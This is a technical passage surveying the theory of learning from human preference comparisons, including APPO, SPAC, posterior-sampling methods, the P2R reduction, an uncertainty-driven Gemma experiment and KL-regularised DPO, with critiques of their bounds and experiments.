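Let $M_r$, $M_f$ and $M_P$ be the numbers of candidate rewards, value functions and transition models at each step, and let $C_{\text{traj}}$ be the trajectory coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. If $\lambda$ is above $C_{\text{traj}}$ but of the same order, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ APPO's loss is at most of order

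$$C_{\text{traj}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H\log(M_r/\delta)}{N}} + r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HK\log(HM_f/\delta),\, \log(HM_P/\delta)\}}{n}} + r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{K}}.$$

Write $r^k$ for the reward that $f^k$ determines. The proof splits the loss of each round's policy into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^k) ={}& \underbrace{D_{r^*}(\pi^*) - D_{\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\text{fitting error}} \\
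&+ \underbrace{D_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - D_{r^k}(\pi^*) + D_{r^k}(\pi^k) - D_{r^*}(\pi^k)}_{\text{game error}} \\
&+ \underbrace{D_{r^k}(\pi^*) - D_{r^k}(\pi^k)}_{\text{policy error}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The fitting error is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}\,\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ bounds the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ on pairs like those in the data. Zhan and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood and show that $\epsilon_N$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt{H\log(M_r/\delta)/N}$.

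For the game error, coverage gives $D_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - D_{r^k}(\pi^*) \le C_{\text{traj}}E(r^k) \le \lambda E(r^k)$. The follower could also have chosen the value function of the true reward. Since it chose $f^k$ instead, we have, apart from sampling errors,

$$D_{r^k}(\pi^k) + \lambda E(r^k) \le D_{r^*}(\pi^k) + \lambda E(r^*).$$

Together these bound the game error by $\lambda E(r^*)$, which is at most $\lambda\epsilon_N$. The learner never has to check whether a reward function belongs to a confidence set.

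The policy error can be large in any one round, but its average over $K$ rounds is at most of order $r_{\max}H\sqrt{\log A/K}$. This bound is standard for the exponential update and holds for any sequence of bounded value functions.

The published proof appears to omit a factor of $\lambda$ when it bounds the sampling error of the penalty. If so, the middle term of the theorem needs an extra factor of about $C_{\text{traj}}$, and the required number of unlabelled trajectories grows by a factor of about $C_{\text{traj}}^2$.

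### How much data APPO needs

The table gives the data needed for a loss of $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and using the theorem as published. FREEHAND can learn the transitions from its labelled pairs, but Kang and Oh separately count the trajectories used to learn them.

| | FREEHAND with unknown transitions | APPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled pairs | $C_{\text{pref}}^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | $C_{\text{traj}}^2\kappa^2H\log(M_r/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ |
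| Trajectories for the other estimates | $C_P^2r_{\max}^2H^2\log(HM_P/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | $r_{\max}^4H^5\log A\,\log(HM_f/\delta)/\epsilon^4$ |

Kang and Oh say that the two methods need the same order of labelled data, which is true of the dependence on $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$. The extra $H$ isn't a real difference either, because a separate reward function for each step gives $M_r^H$ candidates in total. But $C_{\text{pref}}^2$ is at most $C_{\text{traj}}$, so APPO's bound can be larger by a factor of $C_{\text{traj}}$, which means up to 16 times as many labels for a target with $C_{\text{traj}} = 16$.

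The difference in unlabelled data is much larger. With total rewards of at most 1, ten steps, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and logarithms of class sizes equal to 20, APPO's bound requires about 28 billion unlabelled trajectories, while FREEHAND's requires 800,000 if $C_P = 2$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the first number by 16 and the second by 4.

APPO's $1/\epsilon^4$ rate arises because it evaluates every policy on the same dataset that produced it. Each policy depends on all the value functions chosen so far, so the proof has to cover about $M_f^K$ possible policies, and the logarithm of that number is $K\log M_f$. The number of rounds $K$ must grow like $1/\epsilon^2$, which gives $1/\epsilon^4$ overall. Kang and Oh also analyse a version that can run its policies in a simulator. It needs only about $1/\epsilon^2$ offline trajectories, but also about $1/\epsilon^2$ new ones in each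 of about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

### In what sense APPO is efficient

Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient. It avoids searching over policies because a formula gives each new policy. In a large problem, a neural network can only approximate this formula, but deep reinforcement learning has standard methods for that.

Finding the value function in each round is harder. Kang and Oh acknowledge that this minimisation is generally non-convex. They use gradient methods for it, but the theorem assumes an exact solution. The example above would take about 14,000 rounds, with one minimisation in each.

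The proof only requires $f^k$ to score no worse in the follower's problem than the value function of the true reward, which is slightly weaker than requiring the exact minimum. If $f^k$ scores worse by $e_k$, the average of the $e_k$ adds to the final loss. But a learner can't check this condition because the true reward is unknown.

For a linear class, the minimisation becomes a linear program. If $f$ is a weighted sum of known features, the estimated advantage is linear in the weights, and the penalty is an average of absolute values of linear expressions. Replacing each absolute value with a new variable and two linear constraints lets a solver find the exact minimum. The problem is convex only because of a strong assumption that the value function of every policy APPO might reach is linear in the features. This assumption holds in the tabular case and when the rewards and transitions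 are linear in the features.

For other classes, too, the theorem assumes that the class contains the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. The proof uses only the value functions of the true reward, but it uses them for every policy APPO visits, and nobody can list those policies in advance. FREEHAND doesn't require a class of value functions.

The remaining difficulty is choosing $\lambda$, which must exceed the unknown $C_{\text{traj}}$ of the optimal policy. The same proof works for any target policy whose coefficient is at most $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ determines which policies APPO can compete with. At $\lambda = 16$, these include the policy that returns the best of 16 draws from $\mu$. A larger $\lambda$ allows more target policies but increases the error bound for all of them. FREEHAND's guarantee covers every target policy at once and doesn't require choosing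 $\lambda$.

### The Meta-World experiment

Kang and Oh tested a practical version of APPO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The datasets came from agents that succeeded about half the time. Methods trained on random or constant rewards fail on these datasets, so a high score requires useful rewards. The simulated annotator compared 25-step segments using the true reward and declared a tie when the rewards differed by 12.5 or less.

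The practical version has no transition model and uses the observed next state instead of an average over possible next states. This substitution is exact only if transitions are deterministic.

The simplest baseline fits a reward for each step and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, a common offline algorithm. APPO uses the same reward model, so the comparison mainly tests how each method turns the fitted reward into a policy. The table gives success rates in per cent with 500 and 1,000 labels, averaged over five random seeds. The last column gives the results for implicit Q-learning with the true rewards.

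| Task | APPO | Simple baseline | True rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button press | 53.5 / 59.0 | 10.1 / 8.5 | 88.3 |
| Button press with wall | 64.3 / 63.0 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 56.3 |
| Dial turn | 81.0 / 81.4 | 61.4 / 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Box close | 18.2 / 34.2 | 29.1 / 27.0 | 93.4 |
| Drawer open | 87.7 / 98.6 | 98.0 / 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Lever pull | 75.8 / 77.0 | 79.3 / 89.0 | 98.5 |
| Sweep into | 24.1 / 18.2 | 28.4 / 26.0 | 78.8 |
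| Sweep | 26.8 / 17.4 | 87.0 / 87.5 | 98.3 |

APPO had the best average rank of the five methods tested, 2.125 against a reported 2.316 for the simple baseline (the baseline's published ranks average 2.3125), but each of the two methods beat the other in eight of the sixteen settings. APPO's average success rate was 55%, against 50% for the baseline, but its lead came entirely from the two button-pressing tasks. On the other six tasks, APPO averaged 53% and the baseline 65%. APPO did far worse on the sweep task, and doubling the number of labels didn't help.

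On two tasks, APPO also beat the policy trained with the true rewards. Better reward learning can't explain that, so part of APPO's success must come from differences between the offline algorithms. In a further test on two tasks with a more varied dataset, APPO beat the baseline, for example by 39% to 26% on dial turn with 1,000 labels.

The experiment shows that APPO can train neural networks and sometimes does very well. It doesn't test the theorem's main prediction about how the loss changes with coverage and the amount of data.

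### SPAC: a likelihood penalty with a growing weight

The likelihood penalty can also work if its weight grows with the dataset. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in SPAC, an algorithm for language models that treats each response as a single action.

A short calculation shows how fast the weight should grow. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient of the target policy and $b$ the logarithm of the class size divided by $\delta$. The analysis behind FREEHAND implies that, with high probability, every reward function in the class has a root-mean-square error on the data of at most order $\kappa\sqrt{L(r) + b/N}$. The follower can therefore understate the target's advantage by at most about $C\kappa\sqrt{L(r) + b/N}$, and doing so costs it $\lambda L(r)$. The true reward also has some excess loss, of up to about $b/N$, because the best-fitting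 function fits some of the noise. Balancing these effects bounds the loss from the penalty by a constant times

$$\frac{C^2\kappa^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda b}{N}.$$

The best weight is $\lambda = C\kappa\sqrt{N/b}$, which gives a loss of order $C\kappa\sqrt{b/N}$, as in FREEHAND's theorem. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the first term never shrinks, which matches the failure in the example with responses A and B. If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $N$, as it does when the learner puts a fixed multiplier on the total loss, the second term never shrinks. This calculation doesn't require a convex class, so a duality gap changes the scores of individual policies but not the rate of the guarantee.

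Ji and colleagues also use a weight proportional to $C\sqrt{N/b}$, but in their theorem they divide it by $\kappa$ instead of multiplying it by $\kappa$. By the calculation above, that choice would put $\kappa^3$ in the bound instead of the $\kappa$ they state.

For $K$ rounds and rewards between $-R$ and $R$, their theorem bounds the loss by a constant times

$$(C\kappa + R)\sqrt{\frac{b}{N}} + R\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{KL}}}{K}}.$$

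Here $c_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimal policy from the initial one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It replaces the $\log A$ in APPO's bound. For responses of 100 tokens, $\log A$ would be about 1,080. If the target is the best of 16 draws from the initial policy, the divergence is at most $\log 16 \approx 2.8$. With $R = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the last term then requires about 280 rounds, ignoring constants, instead of about 108,000 with $\log A$.

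SPAC doesn't need a separate reward model. The exponential update implies that

$$f^k(x,y) = \eta'\log\frac{\pi^{k+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi^k(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt } x,$$

where $\eta'$ is one over the step size. Both parts of the follower's problem compare responses to the same prompt, so the constants cancel. The learner can then substitute this expression for $f^k$ and train the next policy directly, much as DPO does. In each round, the current policy generates a new response to every prompt. Training lowers the probability of these responses relative to those in the dataset, and it also fits the labelled comparisons. With a very large $\lambda$, only the comparisons matter, and a single round is the same as DPO.

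With this substitution, realizability must hold for policies instead of rewards. The true reward is available in every round only if the policy class contains the exact exponential update of each policy SPAC reaches. A language model with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent all of these updates. Training it is also a non-convex problem, and the theorem again assumes an exact minimum.

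Ji and colleagues tested SPAC on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with about 60,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, divided over three rounds. The model's average score on six public benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, common sense and other subjects, rose from 60.1 to 64.5 after three rounds of SPAC, compared with 62.0 after DPO. SPIN, a self-play method that treats the preferred responses as demonstrations, reached 62.7 after one round and fell to 60.6 after three.

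These results come from a single random seed and a modified algorithm. The weight in the theorem grows like $\sqrt{N}$ multiplied by the coverage coefficient, and $\sqrt{N}$ alone is about 140 for the 20,000 comparisons in one round. Ji and colleagues found that weights this large can make training unstable, so they used a weight of 1 and passed the follower's other term through a log-sigmoid function to limit its size. The benchmarks also measure correct answers, while the theorem concerns the reward behind the annotators' preferences.

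## Can random draws or a reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning replace optimistic search?

An online learner can explore by posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, instead of searching for the most optimistic reward function. It starts with a prior probability for every candidate reward function and updates these probabilities after each comparison. In each episode, it draws one candidate at random according to the current probabilities and plays the policy that would be best if that candidate were correct. The learner tries uncertain options because some draws favour them.

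In the earlier example, A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and C beat A in both of their comparisons. If the prior treats every difference in reward from −4 to 4 as equally likely, about 94% of posterior draws rate C above A, so the learner usually tries C. If C then lost its next nine comparisons with A, that share would fall to about 1%. An optimistic learner also tries C and then gives it up, but it has to find an extreme member of the confidence set, while posterior sampling needs only a typical one.

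The random draw also replaces the maximum in the regret proof. Let $r_t$ be the reward function drawn in episode $t$ and $\pi_t$ the best policy for it. Take the previous episode's policy as the reference in the advantage $D_r$. If the transitions are known, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\right] &= \mathbb{E}\left[D_{r^*}(\pi^*) - D_{r^*}(\pi_t)\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[D_{r_t}(\pi_t) - D_{r^*}(\pi_t)\right].
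\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because, if $r^*$ is drawn from the prior, $r_t$ and $r^*$ have the same distribution given the past comparisons. The remaining error concerns the advantage of $\pi_t$ over the previous policy, and the learner can reduce this error by comparing a trajectory from each policy.

This argument bounds only the Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over the prior. If the prior gives the true reward function a probability of one in a thousand, the regret under that function can be up to a thousand times the average.

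### Random noise with linear rewards

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, first apply randomness in a setting where they can prove a worst-case guarantee. Their algorithm PR-LSVI assumes that per-step rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. In each episode it does the following:

1. It fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have rarely tested.
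2. It works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of the next state by least squares and adding noise to those weights too. Where it has very little data, the noisy estimate could be absurdly large, so it uses the highest possible future reward instead.
3. It runs the policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value, and also runs the previous episode's policy.
4. It asks the annotator to compare the two trajectories only if random draws of the reward weights disagree about their difference in reward by more than $\epsilon$ on average.

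Unlike PbOP, PR-LSVI can plan backwards, because it represents uncertainty as noise in the reward weights, and the noisy reward is still a sum of per-step rewards. It also doesn't need to search for the best pair of policies, since the second policy is always the previous one.

The running time is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the number of actions when there are finitely many actions and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Wu and Sun say that no earlier algorithm was both computationally efficient and guaranteed to have worst-case regret sublinear in $T$, even for tabular problems.

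Let $B$ bound the length of the reward weights and let $\gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2}$. With high probability, up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

$$\epsilon T\sqrt{d} + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3,$$

and the number of comparisons is at most of order $d^4\gamma^4/\epsilon^2$. A higher threshold $\epsilon$ saves comparisons but increases regret. If $\epsilon = T^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ up to 1/2, the regret grows like $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of comparisons like $T^{2\beta}$. For a million episodes, leaving out all other factors, this gives:

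| $\beta$ | Regret | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 |

Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues which implies that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in its dependence on $T$.

However, the other factors are very large. Under Bradley-Terry-Luce, $\kappa$ is at least 4, so $\gamma$ is at least 2. With ten features and ten steps, the last term of the regret bound is at least 800 trillion. Ignoring constants, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for tens of trillions of episodes. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose. The theorem is therefore mainly evidence that, for linear problems, an algorithm can be computationally efficient and have slowly growing regret.

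### Posterior sampling for general classes

For non-linear rewards, Wu and Sun propose PbTS, which draws one reward function and one transition model from their posteriors and plans for that pair. As in PR-LSVI, the algorithm compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy, and it skips the preference query if random draws predict nearly the same answer.

Its Bayesian regret is at most of order

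$$\epsilon T + H^2 d_P\sqrt{T\log\mathcal{N}_P} + \kappa\, d_R\sqrt{T\log\mathcal{N}_R},$$

up to logarithms. Here $\mathcal{N}_P$ and $\mathcal{N}_R$ are bracketing numbers for the transition models and the reward differences. The dimensions $d_P$ and $d_R$ are a version of the eluder dimension that adds up absolute differences between functions instead of squared ones. This version is never larger than the usual one, but it can still be huge. It is at least 196,559 for the single neuron described earlier, because the competing reward functions there agree exactly on all earlier comparisons.

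Planning is much easier in PbTS than in FREEHAND and PbOP, which must plan over many plausible models at once. PbTS plans for a single known model, which is an ordinary planning problem if rewards are additive. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, but planning for these can be hard even with one known reward, as the 3-SAT example showed.

With random draws, the hard step is sampling from the posterior, which Wu and Sun identify as the computational bottleneck. An exact sampler could also be used to find the best-fitting reward model. If we copied every comparison many times, the posterior would concentrate on the reward models with the highest likelihood, so a draw from it would give one of them.

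An approximate sampler can go wrong even when the model has only one weight $w$. In the earlier example, response Y has a reward of $|w|$ and Z has a reward of $\max(0, 2w)$. Annotators prefer Y to a third response, whose reward is 0, in 70 of 100 comparisons. With a symmetric prior, positive and negative weights are equally likely, so Z has the higher reward in half of all exact draws and Y in the other half. A learner using exact draws would soon compare Y with Z and find out which is better.

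Many practical samplers instead start at one value of $w$ and move in small random steps, staying longer where the probability is higher. To get from the positive weights to the negative ones, such a sampler must pass through zero, where the posterior density is about 3,700 times lower than at its peaks. With 700 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the density at zero would be more than $10^{35}$ times lower. If the sampler started among the positive weights, the learner would then choose Z in every episode and compare it with the previous episode's Z, which gives no information. If the true weight were −0.85, the learner would keep losing 0.85 in reward every episode.

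Engineers often approximate a posterior by training several networks on randomly resampled data. Wu and Sun note that this has worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning, but their theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior.

### The Bellman eluder dimension

A learner can also draw a value function instead of a reward function and a transition model. It then doesn't have to plan, because it can pick the action with the highest drawn value in each state. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) analyses such a method. It measures the complexity of the value class by its Bellman eluder dimension, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) introduced for ordinary rewards in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*.

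The definition starts from the Bellman residual of a value function $f$ at step $h$,

$$g_h^f(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - r_h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a')\right].$$

The residual measures how far $f$ is from being consistent with the next reward and its own value at the next step. It is zero everywhere for the optimal value function. A distribution $\nu$ over states and actions is $\alpha$-independent of earlier distributions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ if some $f$ in the class satisfies

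$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\left[g_h^f\right]\right)^2} \le \alpha \quad \text{but} \quad \left|\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[g_h^f\right]\right| > \alpha.$$

The rest of the definition follows the ordinary eluder dimension, but with distributions in place of points, and uses the step with the longest sequence. The distributions can either come from greedy policies for functions in the class or be concentrated on single state-action pairs. Jin and colleagues use whichever gives the smaller dimension.

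Averaging over a distribution can make the eluder dimension much smaller. Suppose a robot at some step sees one of two million images and has only one action. Its earlier actions affect only which of two fixed distributions the image comes from. If the class allows a separate value for every image, its ordinary eluder dimension is two million. But the average residual under any policy is a mixture of two numbers, so any sequence of independent distributions at this step is short.

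Jin and colleagues prove that the Bellman eluder dimension is small for tabular and linear problems. If the value class is complete, it is also at most the largest ordinary eluder dimension of the class at any step. They construct problems where it is at most 5 while the ordinary dimension is arbitrarily large.

Feng and Fu state a regret bound of order

$$H\kappa\sqrt{d_{\text{BE}}\,T\log(H\mathcal{N}/\delta)},$$

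where $d_{\text{BE}}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ are the Bellman eluder dimension and bracketing number of an enlarged value class. In its dependence on $T$ and the dimension, this matches the bound that Jin and colleagues prove for ordinary rewards. It comes with several problems:

- The enlarged class has to contain every average that a posterior could produce. It stays linear if the original class is linear, but Feng and Fu acknowledge that a finite class may end up with a bound proportional to $T$. They leave open whether other manageable classes remain manageable.
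- To calculate the likelihood of a comparison, the learner has to recover rewards from a value function, which requires the transitions. The main analysis assumes they are known. Feng and Fu suggest estimating them by counting, but this works only if the learner visits the same states repeatedly.
- They give $\kappa = 2$ for the logistic link, but the correct value is never below 4 and grows like $e^H$.
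- The proof appears to treat a bound on errors in complete comparisons as a bound on errors at each step. Comparisons don't determine rewards step by step. Adding 1 to every first-step reward and subtracting 1 from every second-step reward leaves all comparisons unchanged.

Until someone resolves the last point, the theorem is weaker evidence than the PbTS theorem. Feng and Fu also identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck of their method.

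### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues take a different approach, which lets an existing reinforcement learning algorithm do the exploring. Their Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) supplies the algorithm with approximate rewards. It first runs a random policy once to obtain the fixed trajectory $\tau_0$. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface does the following:

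1. If it has already given $\tau$ a reward, it returns the same number.
2. If all plausible reward functions agree on $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ to within $2\epsilon_0$, it returns the value under any one of them.
3. Otherwise, it asks annotators to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ $m$ times and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward through the inverse of the link function. It then discards every reward function whose total squared error on the differences measured so far is too large.

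The standard algorithm has to tolerate small errors. Wang and colleagues call it $g(\epsilon)$-robust if it still finds an $\epsilon$-optimal policy when every reward is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon_0 = g(\epsilon)/2$, the combined method needs the same number of episodes as the standard algorithm, and the number of comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2\kappa^2}{g(\epsilon)^2},$$

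up to logarithms. Here $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class after adding an arbitrary constant to each function.

One factor of $d$ comes from the number of trajectories that trigger questions. At each of these, a plausible reward function is clearly wrong despite fitting the earlier measurements, which can happen at most $d$ times. The other factors come from $m$, which is of order $d\kappa^2/g(\epsilon)^2$. Annotators can answer the $m$ repeated questions for each trajectory in one batch, so training pauses for feedback at most $d$ times.

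For a tabular problem, the standard algorithm can be UCBVI-BF, which adds uncertainty bonuses to its value estimates. It needs a reward at every step, so annotators compare single state-action pairs by their immediate reward. The combined method is computationally efficient and needs on the order of $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons.

With ten states, four actions, ten steps and one-step rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within 1 of the best takes about 40,000 episodes and 4.2 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of comparisons is probably higher than necessary, since learning the reward of each of the 40 state-action pairs separately to within $\epsilon/H$ would take about 100,000 in total. The proof requires more precision because it must keep the sum of all the squared errors small.

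### What the reduction leaves to the standard algorithm

For general value classes, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with GOLF, an algorithm by Jin and colleagues. GOLF keeps all value functions whose squared Bellman error on past data is nearly as small as possible, picks the one that predicts the highest reward from the initial state, and follows its greedy policy. Picking that function is again a constrained and usually non-convex optimisation problem over a confidence set, which Jin and colleagues say can't be solved efficiently in general. The reduction separates this problem from the preference feedback but doesn't remove it.

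The interface's second step also requires solving a smaller optimisation problem, which is to find the largest disagreement between plausible reward functions. The problem involves only one trajectory at a time, so a regression oracle can solve it as described earlier.

Both UCBVI-BF and GOLF require a reward at every step. If annotators can judge only complete trajectories, P2R needs an algorithm that learns from one number per episode. Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE for this purpose. The adapted algorithm searches jointly over policies and all plausible reward functions and transition models for the combination with the highest value, so P2R still requires the full optimistic search in this case.

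Meeting the robustness requirement can also take many comparisons. Wang and colleagues show how to convert any algorithm that uses $C$ episodes into one that tolerates errors of $1/C$, but the number of comparisons then grows with $C^2$, a factor of 100 million for 10,000 episodes. Naturally robust algorithms avoid this factor.

Another weakness is that the fixed trajectory $\tau_0$ comes from a random policy, and comparisons with a weak reference give little information about good trajectories. Wu and Sun compare with the previous policy instead, which should reduce this problem in practice, although their bounds still contain $\kappa$.

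Wang and colleagues also modify OMLE to use preferences directly. Their P-OMLE keeps the reward functions and transition models with nearly the highest likelihood, acts on the most optimistic combination, and uses one comparison with $\tau_0$ in each round. Its query bound grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the rewards, whereas the bound for P2R with OMLE grows with roughly the cube of that dimension. Because P-OMLE uses a comparison in every round, its bound also grows with the difficulty of learning the transitions. P-OMLE needs fewer comparisons for complex reward classes, but its optimisation is no easier.

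### Approximate uncertainty in a language model

Language model developers can't sample exactly from a posterior over reward networks, but a rough approximation may still help them choose useful comparisons. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026).

Their reward model has one main output and 100 additional ones, all computed from the same internal representation of the text. Each additional output is the sum of the main estimate, a small fixed random network and a small network trained on the comparisons. Training should make the 100 outputs agree where the data are informative, and the random networks keep them different elsewhere. The small networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

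For each prompt, the language model generates 16 responses. From all the pairs, the algorithm selects for feedback the one where the predicted probability that one response beats the other varies most across the 100 outputs. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The algorithm updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.

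With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Using uncertainty to choose pairs explains only part of this tenfold gain. The offline version compared only responses from the original model, and collecting data from the improving model helped considerably. So did a small positive constant in the policy update, which prevented a performance collapse that affected earlier online methods. But the full method also did better than an online version that chose its pairs at random, which supports using uncertainty.

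In the robot experiments of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, choosing pairs by disagreement often did worse than choosing them at random. This may be because all 16 responses here come from the current language model, so a disagreement between them is more likely to matter for improving it.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with one million comparisons matching what would take offline RLHF one billion. They extrapolate this from fitted curves with two parameters each. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

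The annotator was also simulated, using a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro that made its choices according to the Bradley-Terry model. The final win rates came from the same simulator. The results don't show whether the gain would hold with real annotators, who can be inconsistent. The paper deliberately omits some details needed to reproduce the results.

The paper gives no regret bound for its algorithm, and Wu and Sun's theorem for PbTS doesn't apply to the algorithm. That theorem requires exact posterior draws and an optimal policy for each draw. The 100 outputs are not known to approximate a posterior. The algorithm uses them only to choose questions, and it trains the language model gradually on the main reward estimate.

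## How does regularisation towards a reference policy change the problem?

Developers of language models rarely maximise a learned reward on its own. They subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning began. With prompts $x$ and responses $y$, the regularised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

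KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses from $\pi$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give one reason for the penalty: a policy that only maximises a safety reward could refuse to answer anything.

### The optimal policy has a formula

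For any reward function $r$, define the policy

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_r(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. Suppose the reference policy gives a weak response 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the good response has a reward higher by 1. The optimal policy gives the good response 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

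The formula removes the search over policies, but sampling from $\pi_r$ can still be slow because $Z_r$ is a sum over all possible responses. A learner can avoid computing $Z_r$ by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability that rises with its reward. Xiong and colleagues calculate that if the best response's reward is 1 higher than a typical one's and $\beta = 0.1$, the learner accepts about one response in 22,000. They propose passing through a series of policies with gradually weaker penalties. With 11 stages, the learner accepts more than a third of the candidates at each stage.

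### Turning a loss on rewards into a loss on policies

The formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when annotators compare two of them. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry-Luce likelihood gives the DPO loss,

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right),$$

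where annotators preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$. If the policy class consists of exactly the policies $\pi_r$ for the candidate rewards, minimising this loss gives the regularised optimum for the best-fitting reward.

DPO therefore still makes no allowance for uncertainty in its estimate. In the earlier example, response C beat A in their only two comparisons. If the class allows any policy, the loss keeps falling as the odds of C over A rise, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty doesn't stop this, because DPO has already used it to convert rewards into policies. Xiong and colleagues likewise argue that DPO needs data covering all prompts and responses to reach the optimal policy.

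### Pessimism and optimism as one added term

A pessimistic learner can include the KL penalty in the penalised game from the Lagrangian version of FREEHAND:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed source of responses, and $L(r)$ is again the excess loss of $r$ on the comparisons.

Suppose the learner may swap the maximum and the minimum. It can then use the formula to find the best policy for each $r$, which has the value $\beta\log Z_r$. The inverted formula turns $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$ into $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})] + \beta\log Z_r$. The two terms with $Z_r$ cancel, and what remains, apart from constants, is

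$$\min_\pi\Big\{\lambda L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\log\pi(y \mid x)]\Big\}.$$

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from $\mu$. Engineers already know how to minimise it, and the problem no longer contains a confidence set or an adversary. In 2024, Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed a supervised loss as a regulariser for offline preference data.

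Suppose the only responses are A and C, the reference is uniform, $\beta = 1$, and $\mu$ always produces A. The term $-\log\pi(\text{A})$ then equals the loss from one extra comparison that A wins. If C has won two real comparisons and the extra one has equal weight, the learned policy picks C two thirds of the time, whereas without the term it would always pick C. After 200 real wins for C, the policy with the term would pick C 99.5% of the time.

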